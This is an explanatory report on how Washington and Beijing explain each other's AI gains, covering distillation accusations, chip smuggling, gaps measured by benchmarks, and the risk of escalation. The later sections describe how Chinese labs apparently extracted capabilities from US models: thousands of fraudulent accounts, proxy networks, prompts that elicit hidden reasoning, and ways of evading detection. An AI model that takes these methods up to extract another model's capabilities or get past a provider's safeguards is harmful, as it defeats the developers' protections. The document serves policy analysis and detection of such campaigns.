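# How states attribute rivals' AI gains and how misattribution affects escalation

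## What does it mean to attribute a rival's AI progress?

In the study of international security, attribution is a judgment about who did something, why they did it, or what caused it. The term is most familiar from cyber intrusions, where investigators try to identify who carried them out. Governments now make similar judgments about progress in artificial intelligence. Suppose a foreign laboratory releases a model that performs far better than another government's officials expected, and reports having built it for a small fraction of the usual cost. The officials have to explain this to their ministers. The laboratory's researchers may have found a better method, had more chips than anyone had counted, or trained their model on answers collected from a foreign competitor's model. Each explanation supports a different policy, and the officials may have to choose one before they have much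 evidence.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. US policy circles reacted with alarm and confusion, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, and an argument began over whether China had found a fundamentally better way to build AI.

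### Source, actor and intent

Officials attributing a rival's AI progress have to make three separate judgments. Source attribution concerns what produced the gain, such as the rival's own research, purchased chips, copying or theft. Actor attribution concerns who carried out an act such as an intrusion or sabotage. Intent attribution concerns why the actor did it, and whether its government ordered it, knew of it or tolerated it. A misattribution is a mistake in any of these judgments, including a false accusation or a failure to notice real theft.

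Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Lin's Hoover Institution essay, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, gives an invented example. A US military computer in San Francisco is attacked from an 84-year-old woman's machine in Arkansas, which an intruder in Greece has taken over. The intruder is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer, who mentioned over dinner that the San Francisco facility was giving him trouble. Investigators could trace every machine, and even name the intruder, without knowing which country to blame. Lin argues that identifying the machine and the intruder is a matter of fact, while assigning ultimate responsibility depends heavily on law, policy and politics.

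In *Beyond Attribution*, written for the Atlantic Council, Healey (2012) argued that "who is to blame?" can matter more to policymakers than "who did it?" He proposed a spectrum of state responsibility, since a government may ignore, encourage, support or conduct an attack. The legal test is narrower. According to a Canadian statement published by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, a state is responsible for private actors when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, a list that does not include merely knowing about their actions.

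All three judgments appear, at different strengths, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory the three US security agencies issued that September. The agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had copied capabilities from American models, and called this copying the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They were more careful about the Chinese government, saying that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies could be right that the copying happened and wrong about what Beijing knew. A reader who took "awareness" to mean that Beijing ordered the copying would be misreading the advisory.

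Knowledge can be patchy inside a company too. After the US company Anthropic traced copying to DeepSeek, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a commentary by a developer of open models, guessed that a small team had done it and that much of DeepSeek's training organisation did not know.

Proof of copying also does not show that the copying produced the gain. The US agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied from to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. The entry may refer to later updates of the DeepSeek models, but copying from GPT-5 cannot explain the version of R1 that surprised Washington in January.

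### Where a gain can come from

Much of what goes into a strong model comes from ordinary sources. The developer's own research yields better training methods and cleaner data, so the same hardware produces a more capable model. Chips limit how large a model the developer can train and how many experiments it can run. Skilled people bring know-how when they change employer or country, usually lawfully. Published papers, code and whole models are available to everyone.

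The whole models in that last group are open-weight models, which means their developers publish the learned parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model. A laboratory that builds on a foreign open-weight model and complies with its licence has stolen nothing, though part of its progress still began abroad.

Legal purchase covers chips, rented computing time and paid access to other companies' models. Export controls determine what is legal by requiring a licence to supply certain technology, such as advanced chips, to named countries or companies. The US Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. These rules change, so a chip that a Chinese laboratory could hardly get except by smuggling one year may be sold to it under licence the next. In January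 2026, according to Just Security, the Trump administration stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to Chinese commercial buyers, and began to decide case by case.

Smuggled hardware reaches the developer in breach of export controls. A senior US official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest at the time. Chinese laboratories have also used US chips through cloud companies in third countries, and have physically carried training data to computing clusters in Southeast Asia. Whether these practices count as purchase or evasion depends on the rules in force when they occur.

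Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. A developer sends a large set of questions or tasks to the stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work and use the grades in training. In the original technique, which the researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the weaker model learned from more than the stronger model's final answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the weaker model learned to match those probabilities as well as the fragment chosen. Companies that sell access to their models do not expose the information this requires, so Interconnects describes today's practice as closer to making synthetic training data.

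Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of copying from its Claude models, but also called distillation "widely used and legitimate". Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, routinely distil their own products into smaller and cheaper ones. Anthropic, writing as an injured competitor, objected to the use of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which breached its terms of service and its ban on users in certain regions. The line between legitimate and illegitimate distillation is not always so clear. The US agencies say that the models Moonshot AI, another of the accused companies, used for distillation include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gave away. China's commerce ministry replied that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

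Distillation differs from stealing secrets or parameters because it does not necessarily involve a model's source code or internal parameters, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. A thief who copies the parameter file has the entire model at once, and one who takes design documents learns how its makers built it. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

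Finally, the state may help with subsidies, cheap electricity, government orders or, covertly, material stolen by an intelligence service. Officials can easily misread the signs of such help. Researchers at the Jamestown Foundation found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Those contracts show that the army is a customer, but not that it helped build the models.

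A strong model usually draws on several of these sources at once, because they feed a single process. Copied answers are of little use without chips to train on and engineers who know how to blend the answers into the training data. Interconnects notes that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes, depends on the model's own attempts, which a competitor's answers cannot replace. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power at that stage.

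One source can also partly replace another. A laboratory that cannot get enough chips can pay for answers from someone else's model and so benefit from the computing power behind them. Tighter export controls may therefore push a laboratory toward distillation without making its own research any less real. A careful source attribution gives each source a share of the credit based on its counterfactual contribution, meaning how much smaller or later the gain would have been without it. Outsiders find this hard to measure, as Just Security concedes even while arguing for sanctions.

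### Ways of being wrong

To sort the possible errors, it helps to pretend for a moment that every gain is either home-grown or taken.

| | Officials judge the gain home-grown | Officials judge the gain taken |
|---|---|---|
| **The gain is home-grown** | Correct. The usual answer is to compete. | False accusation. It tempts a government to punish the rival, tighten controls and underrate the rival's researchers. |
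| **The gain is taken** | Missed theft. It tempts a government to overrate the rival's researchers and race them, while the leak stays open. | Correct. The usual answer is to close the leak and perhaps impose a penalty. |

The pressure to race has a precedent in the Manhattan Project, the US atomic bomb programme. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several of its scientists later came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had largely driven the project's incautious pace. Those assessments misjudged how far the rivals had got, not whether they had stolen anything, but a state that misses a theft overestimates its rival in much the same way. Even with correct facts, a state can respond in different ways. Several analysts took DeepSeek's success as a reason to restrict China's AI efforts, for instance through export controls, rather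 than to speed up US efforts.

A false accusation does damage partly because officials may rely on the forecast that comes with it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting and blocking the copying, Axios reported. That prediction is reasonable if copying explains most of the gain. But if the rival's own research explains most of it, blocking will do little to slow the rival, and officials who relied on the prediction will be surprised a second time. On Beijing's stated view, the American charge belongs in the table's upper right-hand cell. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said in reply to the September advisory that China's advances came from "self-reliance", according to *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026).

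The same scheme applies to setbacks. If a training run collapses or a fire damages a data centre, the government whose project suffered must decide whether anyone caused it on purpose. Sabotage here means deliberate covert damage to a rival's project.

| | Officials judge it an accident | Officials judge it sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **It is an accident** | Correct. Engineers repair the fault. | False alarm. It tempts a government to retaliate against a rival that did nothing, and the real fault may survive. |
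| **It is sabotage** | Missed sabotage. It tempts a government to repair the wrong thing and leave the saboteur's access intact. | Correct. The government still has to establish who did it and on whose orders. |

Lin points out that investigators of a misbehaving computer must first ask whether anything hostile happened, since a bad input or an innocent programming flaw can look like an attack. They may also become confident that someone acted on purpose long before they know who it was. In a tense rivalry, that gap is dangerous because there is already an obvious suspect.

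Intent attribution is subject to two errors of its own. Investigators may miss a real sponsor because states can hide their part in an intrusion by delegating it to private agents, as *Honing Cyber Attribution* explains. Standard technical methods also produce false positives, in which investigators identify a sponsor where none exists.

How sure officials need to be depends on what they plan to do. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treated attribution as a matter of degree, shaped by the political stakes, and Lin makes the required confidence depend on both the act and the planned response. To put a company on the Entity List, US officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. A criminal court would require far more, and a president considering a covert attack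 should too. But a finding good enough for a trade restriction can stay in circulation, and officials may later use it to justify a more serious action.

### Escalation

Escalation is any economic, covert or military step that makes a conflict more severe or wider. Analysts often describe it as a ladder, and the sanctions plan in Just Security is a short economic example. The US would first put three Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. It would then bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and sanction individuals who took part in the copying. Full blocking sanctions on the laboratories would come last. The plan is gradual because imposing the harshest sanctions immediately would risk provoking retaliation, and each step would have stated conditions for reversing it. China's most consequential way to retaliate would be to restrict exports of critical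 minerals, which it has done before.

Covert activity that uses AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without going through the stages in between, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), and it is unclear where states' red lines on AI are. A government might attack a rival's data centres with little idea of how seriously the rival would take it.

Preventive war is the most extreme response. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have resorted to it when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but argues that they are unlikely to do so over AI. Destroying a rival's programme might not be feasible, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear-armed state to stop work that looks harmless.

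## How do Washington and Beijing explain each other's AI gains?

Officials look for a hidden cause when a rival's model is better than they expected, so their explanations depend on their expectations. Officials in Washington have usually thought about this in terms of how many months the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones. When Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, American policymakers had been taking comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within a week, the White House had publicly accused Moonshot of copying.

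### How far behind is China?

The US government makes its own estimates at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, according to NIST, its parent agency. CAISI uses a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results. In its formula, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. The analysts can then look for the earlier American model that had about the same ability.

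CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it performed most like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's model scored 800 points on CAISI's ability scale, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek's model.

DeepSeek had published its own test results, in which V4 performed about as well as American models that were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, which makes its figure harder to dismiss as selective. Still, an official who relied on DeepSeek's results and one who relied on CAISI's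 would have differed by six months on how far V4 trailed American models.

Other estimates compare different groups of models or different skills. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index, which it used to compare Chinese models with American ones and later open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also compares open with closed models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general figure based on outside data, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the institute's own tests of hacking skill. Both open-weight models in those tests were Chinese, so the result comes close to a comparison between countries. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking.

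Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which campaigns for open models, estimated how far China's open-weight models trail by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, gave figures without explaining how he reached them. *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (Alper, 2025) reported one from a conference speech, and Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reported another a year later.

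| Date | Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sacks, in Alper | Chinese and US models | 3 to 6 months |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| December 2025 | UK AISI | Open and closed models | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Chinese and US models | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
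| June 2026 | Sacks, on Fox Business | China and the US | 6 to 9 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, by task length | About 4.4 months |
| Autumn 2026 | Barry | Open and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

Sacks's two figures imply that the American lead grew between June 2025 and June 2026. UK AISI, which measured hacking skill, found that the gap between open and closed models, 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, was narrowing. Sacks was arguing against regulation both times, and a short lead suits that argument. The White House also had to narrow his 2025 remark. According to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, it said that Sacks had meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. In January 2026 Trump said that the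 US led "by a lot", while experts told PolitiFact that China was only months behind.

People can draw different lessons from nearly the same number. Four days before Sacks's television appearance, Andrew Strait of UK AISI said that open models might be only five to seven months behind frontier models (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Strait was concerned about how soon anyone could download strong hacking tools, while Sacks was concerned that regulators would use up the lead.

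A lag measured in months also depends as much on the leader's speed as on the follower's. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found in 2026 equals eight points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. The blogger thezvi similarly wrote in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now" when discussing the shrinking Chinese lag.

Percentages can be even more misleading. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea put the best Chinese model 3% behind the best American one, down from about 15% early in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single test, LiveBench. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* noted that in late November the best public American model had 65 points on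 Artificial Analysis's broader index and the best Chinese model had 47. New American models had come out in between, and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. Still, a minister who saw only the first comparison would have had very different expectations of the next Chinese model's abilities from one who saw only the second.

These estimates exclude models that developers have built but not released. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to Business Today's summary, *'Stop training new models'*, Mills found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models were far more capable than their public ones. The real American lead may therefore be longer than any figure in the table. China may have hidden models too, but most people outside the laboratories, including the security specialist Alex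 Stamos, can only guess. "It is quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good," he said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American opinion tracks fear of a secret Chinese advantage more closely than it tracks benchmark results. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Almost any Chinese release can surprise an official who has no settled expectations.

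### The American account

Americans reacted to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 more because of its reported cost than because of how many months China trailed the US. The $5.6 million training figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, a model it had released about a month before R1. Investors had assumed that a strong model required an enormous budget, and the launch briefly cut the value of large US technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars, according to NDTV.

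Outside estimates support the idea that DeepSeek trained R1 with little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Grok 3, which the US company xAI introduced a month later, scored about the same on Epoch's index but took nearly 90 times as many, though Grok 3 may have been unusually wasteful. One would expect a small training run whether DeepSeek had found better methods or had trained R1 on answers from other companies' AI models, so Washington could be surprised by the low figure and still not know which had happened.

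In November 2025, CAISI gave a fairly generous explanation of Chinese progress. It tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model yet, though behind the leading American ones. CAISI took the model as a sign of "growing depth" in the Chinese industry, because more companies there were working near the frontier. CAISI's job was to measure the model's abilities, not to find out where they came from. By September 2026, the three US security agencies were saying that Moonshot had used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.

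In February 2026, OpenAI warned lawmakers that DeepSeek had been trying to replicate the performance of American frontier models through distillation, and Anthropic announced that it had found "industrial-scale campaigns" by three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to CNN's Eadicicco in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*. Anthropic counted roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and millions of exchanges with its Claude models.

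OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with the companies they accused. In July, Kimi K3 was selling for 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's leading model until June, and Axios described it as a threat to the prices and valuations of American laboratories. Both American companies were preparing to go public. The competition and the planned listings give them a reason to present cheap rivals as copies. Only they can see their own customer records, so the US government could hardly have examined the accusations without them.

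The accusation became government policy on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent the heads of federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" involving tens of thousands of accounts. He wrote that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The White House was now attributing low costs to copying, whereas fifteen months earlier many people had seen DeepSeek's small budget as proof of a Chinese breakthrough.

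News outlets' summaries of the memo differed on who was accused. Eadicicco described the accused as foreign entities "primarily based in China", which gives their location. Axios opened its report by calling them "China-backed actors", which implies government support, though further down it too described them as mostly based in China. A foreign ministry official in Beijing who read only Axios's opening sentence would have thought Kratsios had accused the Chinese state.

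Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Axios wrote on 17 July that America's commanding lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

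US officials offered their explanation within days. On 21 July Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that the US was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. According to AFP's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, Kratsios wrote on X on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. Until then the White House had spoken only of unnamed entities. His post distinguished covert copying from ordinary distillation, which he called legitimate. NDTV quoted a pseudonymous commentator who objected that K3 had been in internal testing before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June.

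A day after Kratsios's post, the American and British testing institutes published results suggesting that K3 was less of a shock than it had seemed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so about half the time. The tests covered only hacking, and the institutes called them preliminary. thezvi, looking at the model as a whole, guessed that it was about six months behind and called it "somewhat distilled". White House officials may have seen the test results before Kratsios posted, but the public heard an explanation for K3's performance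 before the government published its measurements.

Anthropic had described what three laboratories did to its models, and Kratsios had described how Moonshot built one product. On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI went further and sought to explain the progress of China's AI industry. They wrote that distillation campaigns by Chinese AI companies "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", and named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They also claimed that companies which distil on this scale see "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less on training.

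The agencies inferred the "core" from the scale and sophistication of the copying, which are better evidence of how much the companies wanted American outputs than of how much those outputs helped. The agencies also dismissed the $5.6 million figure as misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. If they are right about the copying, the objection is fair, but it doesn't establish what the full cost would have been.

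The agencies next linked the Chinese government to the six companies' activity, which they said took place "likely with Chinese government awareness." A few pages later, they wrote that "the China-based AI sector" had turned to a comprehensive distillation strategy, again likely with the government's knowledge. Knowing about an industry-wide strategy sounds more like tolerating it as policy than knowing what six firms are doing.

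This advisory was more detailed than earlier American accusations, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek's distilling took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they say it copied from include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. GPT-5, also on the list, has a similar date problem.

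On the day the advisory came out, Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." The reasoning is that a company that depends on copying must wait for something to copy. Like Kratsios's forecast in April, this argument holds only if Chinese gains come mainly from copying.

### Chips

American officials also attribute China's AI gains to laboratories training on American chips they should not have. In the July post, Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used GB300 servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". AFP took this to imply a way around US export controls. The use of servers in Thailand may have been legal at the time, because the Commerce Department did not tighten its rules on renting computing power to Chinese customers until later in 2026.

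The two charges are compatible, and both trace K3 to American technology, but they imply different things about how much of the work Moonshot did itself. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and training a model that size on the newest chips takes a great deal of work, whatever the company has copied. The chips charge therefore makes it less plausible that distillation explains nearly everything. It also leads to a different forecast, since blocking fraudulent accounts would still leave Moonshot with the servers.

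By late November, several reports suggested that restrictions on advanced chips and distillation were having an effect. Tom's Hardware cited reports that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had delayed releases because it could get fewer advanced chips, and that DeepSeek was struggling with American companies' defences against distillation. It expected China's lag of three to six months to grow to as many as nine. DeepSeek has been moving its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei.

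### Other explanations in Washington

Some people in Washington look first to explanations other than theft. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, described Kimi as a genuinely capable model. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, presents Chinese AI as a danger to the US but attributes the models' low prices to efficient computing, compressed models and permissive licences, according to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* ("US report says China's advanced AI systems threaten US national security", 2026).

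Qian thinks that China's engineers, electricity and data, often cited by people who expect it to pull ahead, are smaller advantages than they look. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and electricity does not make up for missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

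These figures help explain why Chinese models are behind, but they also make it more surprising that such small laboratories are only months behind. That is perhaps one reason American officials find copying a persuasive explanation, though efficient engineering would account for the same facts.

### Beijing's account

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the September advisory the next day, crediting self-reliance for China's AI gains. The ministry urged Washington to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and called for more cooperation between the two countries, according to the Associated Press.

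China's embassy in Washington had given a slightly different answer to the April memo. It credited China's "own dedication and effort" but also "international cooperation that delivers mutual benefits", and said that China was becoming "the world's innovation lab". Both answers were short press statements, so the difference may not mean much. The embassy's version is easier to defend because Chinese laboratories train on largely the same web pages as American ones (Qian notes that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese), and many have relied on Nvidia's chips.

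Part of the self-reliance story has independent support. Lea, the Bloomberg analyst, attributed the narrowing gap to growing expertise and to Chinese researchers' skill at adapting models to Chinese hardware. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily on the record-low 3% gap, emphasised that a wider group of Chinese developers was now matching DeepSeek's advances. CAISI had made much the same observation about the field's depth the year before. A wide field of strong companies is hard to attribute to one gifted team, but it is weaker evidence against the American charge of copying, because the security agencies say that six of those companies were doing so.

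Self-reliance is also a goal of Chinese policy, so a spokesperson has reason to say the country has achieved it. Qian warns that outsiders often mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements. The ministry did not address any of the specific charges, such as which models the companies had queried. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, although several leading Chinese laboratories have denied that distillation explains their progress.

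Chinese officials also argue that everybody distils. The commerce ministry replied that Americans distil Chinese models, accusing Washington of a double standard and attributing some American progress to Chinese models. American officials object only to companies distilling covertly, on a huge scale and against the terms of service. The ministry's reply is a weaker answer to that complaint than it would be to an objection to distillation itself, because Chinese developers publish the parameters of many of their best models, and an American company could often distil one without a false account.

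Chinese commentators seem to care most about the argument over American motives. The embassy said it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the US". In September, the magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* published a fuller version of the argument in its editors' introduction to a translation of the CNAS report that Huxiu also carried. The editors wrote that the US controls or influences much of the world's computing, finance, satellite navigation and software, and can use these as weapons, as when Russia's use of some American software was restricted after the invasion of Ukraine. In their view, cheap Chinese models threaten this "hegemonic monopoly", and American hawks invent security threats to lobby for the suppression of China. They told readers that the American report did not represent objective facts.

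This is a claim about intent, and like the American remark about Beijing's awareness, it is hard to check from outside. American companies do have money at stake, but that does not rule out the copying, since a company can have a commercial motive for making a true accusation.

### How Chinese officials read the American lead

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and top intelligence official, published an article on AI risks in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He wrote that some countries and organisations could now quickly find large numbers of software flaws, link them into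 a route of attack and carry out complex intrusions automatically, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

Chen's article assessed what the two models could do and did not claim that anyone had used either against China. Its assessment was close to that of Western governments. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that frontier models could reshape hacking within months. Chen did not mention China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies.

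In Martin's account, the article also does not suggest that the American companies got their abilities through theft or secret help. Chen objected to how the US protects its position, through export controls, "closed-source ecosystems" and monopoly. Chen said that China, by contrast, treats AI as an "international public good" and wants to help poorer countries catch up. The minister's list of six risks began with a domestic one, the threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security from people who use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation.

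*Wenhua Zongheng* gave the US more credit. Its editors described scientific and technological progress as an important cause of American dominance in the twentieth century, and criticized only how Washington uses the resulting systems. Chinese writers can therefore accept that American laboratories earned their lead and still think it unfair that the lead continues. This view overlaps with the American one on chips. Qian considers the shortage of advanced chips the main limit on Chinese computing power, and the export controls that Chen attacked exist largely to maintain that shortage.

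## What evidence can show that a gain was taken from a rival?

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, citing information the US government held. According to the Russian outlet The Insider, he also said that, to avoid detection, Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between several routes to American models. AI researchers complained on X the next day that US officials had not justified the charge (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). People outside the government could examine K3, its release date and the earlier accusations against Moonshot, but not the information Kratsios cited.

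His charge is true only if Moonshot collected answers from Claude, trained K3 on them, and got some of those answers from Fable 5 rather than an older Claude model. A single piece of evidence rarely supports all three claims.

### Account and traffic logs

A company that sells access to a model can record which account sent each request, how the customer paid, where the request came from and what the model answered. These logs are the most direct evidence that someone has been collecting answers, and they sometimes show who it was. In February, Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of about 16 million suspicious exchanges to Moonshot. It had matched data attached to the requests with "the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff", according to *Moonshot, Revisited*, the analyst Colville's account of meeting the company's researchers. Such a match is much better evidence against a particular company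 than a Chinese network address would be.

Investigators often have to infer an account's purpose from its behaviour. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists some of the signs that the three US security agencies told American companies in September to look for. One account may be active at many addresses, requests may arrive day and night without the pauses a human would take, or a new account may go straight to its usage limit. These signs can all have innocent explanations. A business with many programmers may share accounts, and a team evaluating a model may send it thousands of similar questions. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that companies could mistake customers for distillers, or the reverse. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate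 in April that American developers had had "mixed success" in policing misuse of their models and had to balance prevention against easy access.

The content of the requests can make their purpose clearer. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies describe prompts that get a model to look back at one of its own answers and explain how it could have reached it. Most customers have little use for these explanations, but they are very useful to a developer who wants to teach another model to reason, because American companies usually hide their models' real reasoning.

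Distillers also try to make the logs hard to read. Just Security reported that one commercial proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Such a network is a reseller, so an investigator who finds it still has to work out which of its customers wanted the answers. Distillers may also spread a campaign so thinly across several American companies that none of them sees much of it. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data on copying attempts, which should make these dispersed campaigns easier to detect.

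Logs may not record copying at all. A laboratory can buy other people's conversations with a model, a route that *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as elusive. Colville points out that anyone can find datasets that sellers market as Fable 5 outputs for distillation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A laboratory's download of one would not appear in Anthropic's records.

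Even an American company's complete logs don't show what a customer did with the answers it received. The customer may have trained a model on them or only compared them with its own model's answers. Connecting the requests to a finished product takes further work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* that, on the day of Kratsios's accusation, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI had its own logs, but six days after K3's release it either had no answer or was not ready to give one.

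### A model that calls itself Claude

Soon after K3 came out, users circulated a screenshot in which it identified itself as Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic. A model learns what to call itself from its training data, so it may call itself Claude if that data includes conversations in which Claude gives its name.

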